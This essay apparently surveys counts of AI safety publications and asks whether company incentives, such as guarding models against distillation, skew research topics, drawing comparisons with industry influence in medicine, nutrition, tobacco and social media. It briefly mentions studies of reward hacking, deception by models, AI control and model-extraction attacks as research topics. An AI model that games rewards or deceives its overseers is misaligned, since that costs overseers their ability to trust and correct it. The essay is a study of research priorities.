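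The gap in medicine also has a more innocent explanation, which is that Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools, whose staff naturally write about hospitals. The search terms for medicine were also narrow ("hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance"), and only about a quarter of the papers they found were about safety. The copyright numbers are too small to support any conclusion. The copyright search terms mainly concerned copyrighted material and the attribution of content and data, so they would have missed most work on preventing models from being copied.

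### What these counts miss

Strauss and colleagues did not try to measure intellectual-property motives, and the most relevant work is hard to separate out in their categories. They put the theft of model weights under "privacy and security", together with surveillance, poisoned training data and many other subjects. Google DeepMind published a noticeable amount in that category, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to Google's commercial interest in secure cloud services. That would be a motive to sell a product rather than to stop rivals from copying it.

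Their data also end nearly a year before Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and they leave out unpublished work. That omission matters more for this subject than for most, because a distillation detector works better when distillers don't know how it works, so a company could assign a hundred people to the problem and publish nothing.

Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that this may have been for competitive reasons, which fits the reports that the company held back papers. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less in 2024, so the fall is weak evidence of secrecy.

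### Earlier and later counts

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered only technical work on developing AI safely. It included 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. None were about risks from several AI systems interacting, or about keeping a model under control if its aims conflict with its developer's.

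Delaney and colleagues compared these numbers with three incentives a company might have: protecting its reputation, complying with regulation and making its models more useful. Research on human feedback serves all three, especially usefulness. But they left technical measures against model theft out of their count, so the count can't show whether the wish to prevent copying affected the choice of topics.

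They also predicted that companies would have little reason to deliberately build models that misbehave to study them. Anthropic has since published work of this kind, including its study of reward hacking, so incentives don't fully predict what a company will study.

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro published a much larger count, *Whose Safety?*, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. They defined safety more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues did, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

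Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about control, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. Many researchers publish work on these topics in reports and preprints instead, so the true share is probably higher.

Silva and Oduro counted papers by everyone who published at these conferences, including academics with no model to sell. If the whole field publishes little on the dangers that worry people most, pressure inside a few companies can't be the only cause.

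### Research on copying models

Neither of these newer counts measures how much safety research deals with model theft or distillation. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics don't include either subject. They found 190 papers on copyright, consent and provenance, but classed them as ethics, alongside work on the harm AI does to people, so those papers are unlikely to cover much about how companies protect their own models.

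The closest numbers come from computer security. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 different papers on attacks and 518 on defences in the references of 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. The imbalance was much greater in one review on extracting a model through physical signals from the hardware, which cited 4.4 attack papers for every defence paper.

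If companies' demand for protection had drawn academics into the field, we might expect more defences than that. But an attack paper also helps a model's owner by revealing a weakness before a thief finds it. Another explanation, from Zhang, is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack only has to work once, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many different attacks. Companies may also have good defences that they keep secret. Zhang quotes researchers who wrote in a review that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction.

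Research on distillation is active. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, cites recent papers on rewriting reasoning traces, detecting extraction in customer traffic and watermarking a model's reasoning. The Lock-LLM workshop alone listed at least 41 papers. That is more than the 28 conference papers on control, deception, dangerous abilities and biological risk, but the comparison is unfair because workshops accept papers more readily and many of the 41 may have had little to do with copying. A fair comparison would count papers on both subjects at the same conferences, using the same rules.

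### How sponsors influence research in other fields

Medicine and nutrition have better evidence, because researchers there have been able to compare sponsors' topics and read companies' internal documents. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) announced a review of 36 studies of this influence, covering tobacco, food, medicine and other industries. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, seven used internal industry documents, and ten relied on surveys or interviews.

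The 19 comparisons showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Alice Fabbri, who worked on the review, says in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* that medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices. Food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients instead of whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products.

Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects that the food industry sponsored. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of these projects looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% at highly processed food. These figures alone don't show how much the sponsors influenced the choice of topics, because publicly funded researchers may also have studied exercise more often than processed food.

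Internal documents are stronger evidence because they can reveal a sponsor's intentions. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites sugar-industry documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the industry drew attention away from eating less sugar by funding research into enzymes that break up plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay.

Sometimes a funding contract restricts what gets studied. The tobacco company Philip Morris International funded a research foundation on condition that it focus on "tobacco harm reduction", not on tobacco control more broadly, according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*. The 2018 agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company, but a 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence".

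Commercial motives can shape which problems get studied without anyone committing fraud. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies funding research that may be sound but is unlikely to harm them because of its subject. Similarly, a careful paper on distillation defences could be correct and still displace other safety work.

The evidence from universities is less consistent. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies found that working with industry skewed academic research, while others found no significant effect. It also warns that surveys can miss this influence, because researchers may not notice what has affected their choices.

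Social media research offers a closer comparison, because the companies that researchers study also control most of the data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff or received money from them. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the earlier work each paper cited. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

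That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users rather than its product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed what researchers studied or had supported researchers whose interests already suited them. Either would skew the published research. Stricter contracts might protect researchers from pressure, but they would not stop a company from funding only those whose interests already suit it.

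Anyone who repeats this study for AI safety will also have to look beyond the papers' funding statements, because readers could have identified a company tie from the paper itself in only 20% of the social media papers. Nutrition researchers appear to be more open about their funding. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero found that 95% of 121 studies on diet and obesity disclosed their funding sources.

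### Other reasons for the same pattern

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and beliefs about extreme risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity has good reason to study alignment instead of bias in hiring software, and would probably do the same at a charity. Researchers also tend to work with people who share their concerns. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, either safety or ethics.

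Beliefs explain the interest in alignment fairly well. They are harder to reconcile with Silva and Oduro's 28 papers, since people worried about catastrophe should want to test models for dangerous abilities. Some of these people may think interpretability will do more good in the long run.

Researchers may publish so few papers on medicine or persuasion because these subjects are harder to measure. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and that only about 1% of safety papers included studies of people. A researcher can run an automated test overnight, while a hospital trial may take years. Universities and companies both face this difficulty, though, so it doesn't explain why companies published less than universities on these subjects.

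Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that leading AI research has moved to private laboratories with better data, more computing power and more engineers. Limited access to models and these resources helps explain what universities can't study. Companies, however, have records of how millions of people use their products and have still published little about misinformation, so limited access doesn't explain the gaps in their research.

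Fear of legal liability, a commercial motive unrelated to copying, fits those gaps better. If a company documents a danger in its product, a court may later find it negligent for knowing about the danger and doing too little. Delaney and colleagues thought this might discourage companies from building misbehaving models to study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes an allegation by Meta employees that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

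Public and charitable money can also create a research topic. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues had found only two company papers on making AI safe by design, a field that includes this approach. Foundations also influence the debate about companies. Three of them supported the work of Strauss and colleagues, which calls for more research on AI products in everyday use, though that support doesn't make its numbers wrong.

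Company money may have a growing effect on research outside the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that large technology companies are funding more AI papers and that these papers are attracting more citations. A topic that suits a funder could therefore spread to researchers who never received its money. Outsiders would struggle to trace this spread in AI safety. Even Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical safety work with about 800 links in its latest edition, does not compile public funding figures.

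### Data that could separate the explanations

The distillation disputes of 2026 offer a natural test. Developers of closed-weight models have more to lose from copying than developers who already publish their weights. A researcher could measure the share of each group's safety papers that deal with copying, before and after February 2026, and calculate:

effect = (C₂ – C₁) – (O₂ – O₁)

The estimated effect is (C2 − C1) − (O2 − O1), where C is the share for closed-weight developers, O is the share for open-weight developers, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. To use invented figures, if the share rises from 2% to 9% among closed-weight developers and from 2% to 4% among open-weight ones, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The estimate is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and there are few companies to compare.

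A rise could also reflect a real fear of misuse, so the researcher would need to record whether each paper tested for dangerous skills or only for general performance. Anyone could do this for published defences without help from a company.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Protection against copying | Topics at closed-weight and open-weight developers before and after the disputes, and the harm each paper measured |
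| Beliefs about extreme risk | The same people's topics before and after they join or leave a company |
| Ease of measurement | The number of papers on a topic before and after someone releases a good benchmark for it |
| Access to models | Later work by researchers who got inside access, compared with similar applicants who didn't |
| Legal liability | Projects that changed or stopped after lawyers reviewed them |
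| Public or charitable funding | Later work by applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant |

Only the companies hold the most useful data: records of the projects staff proposed, the people and computing power each project received, and the papers managers refused to release. An outside evaluator could read these records in confidence and publish totals by topic and reason for refusal. The totals would reveal little to rivals and would include unpublished work on detecting distillation. But managers might not write down commercial reasons, so the evaluator would also need to interview the researchers whose projects they turned down.
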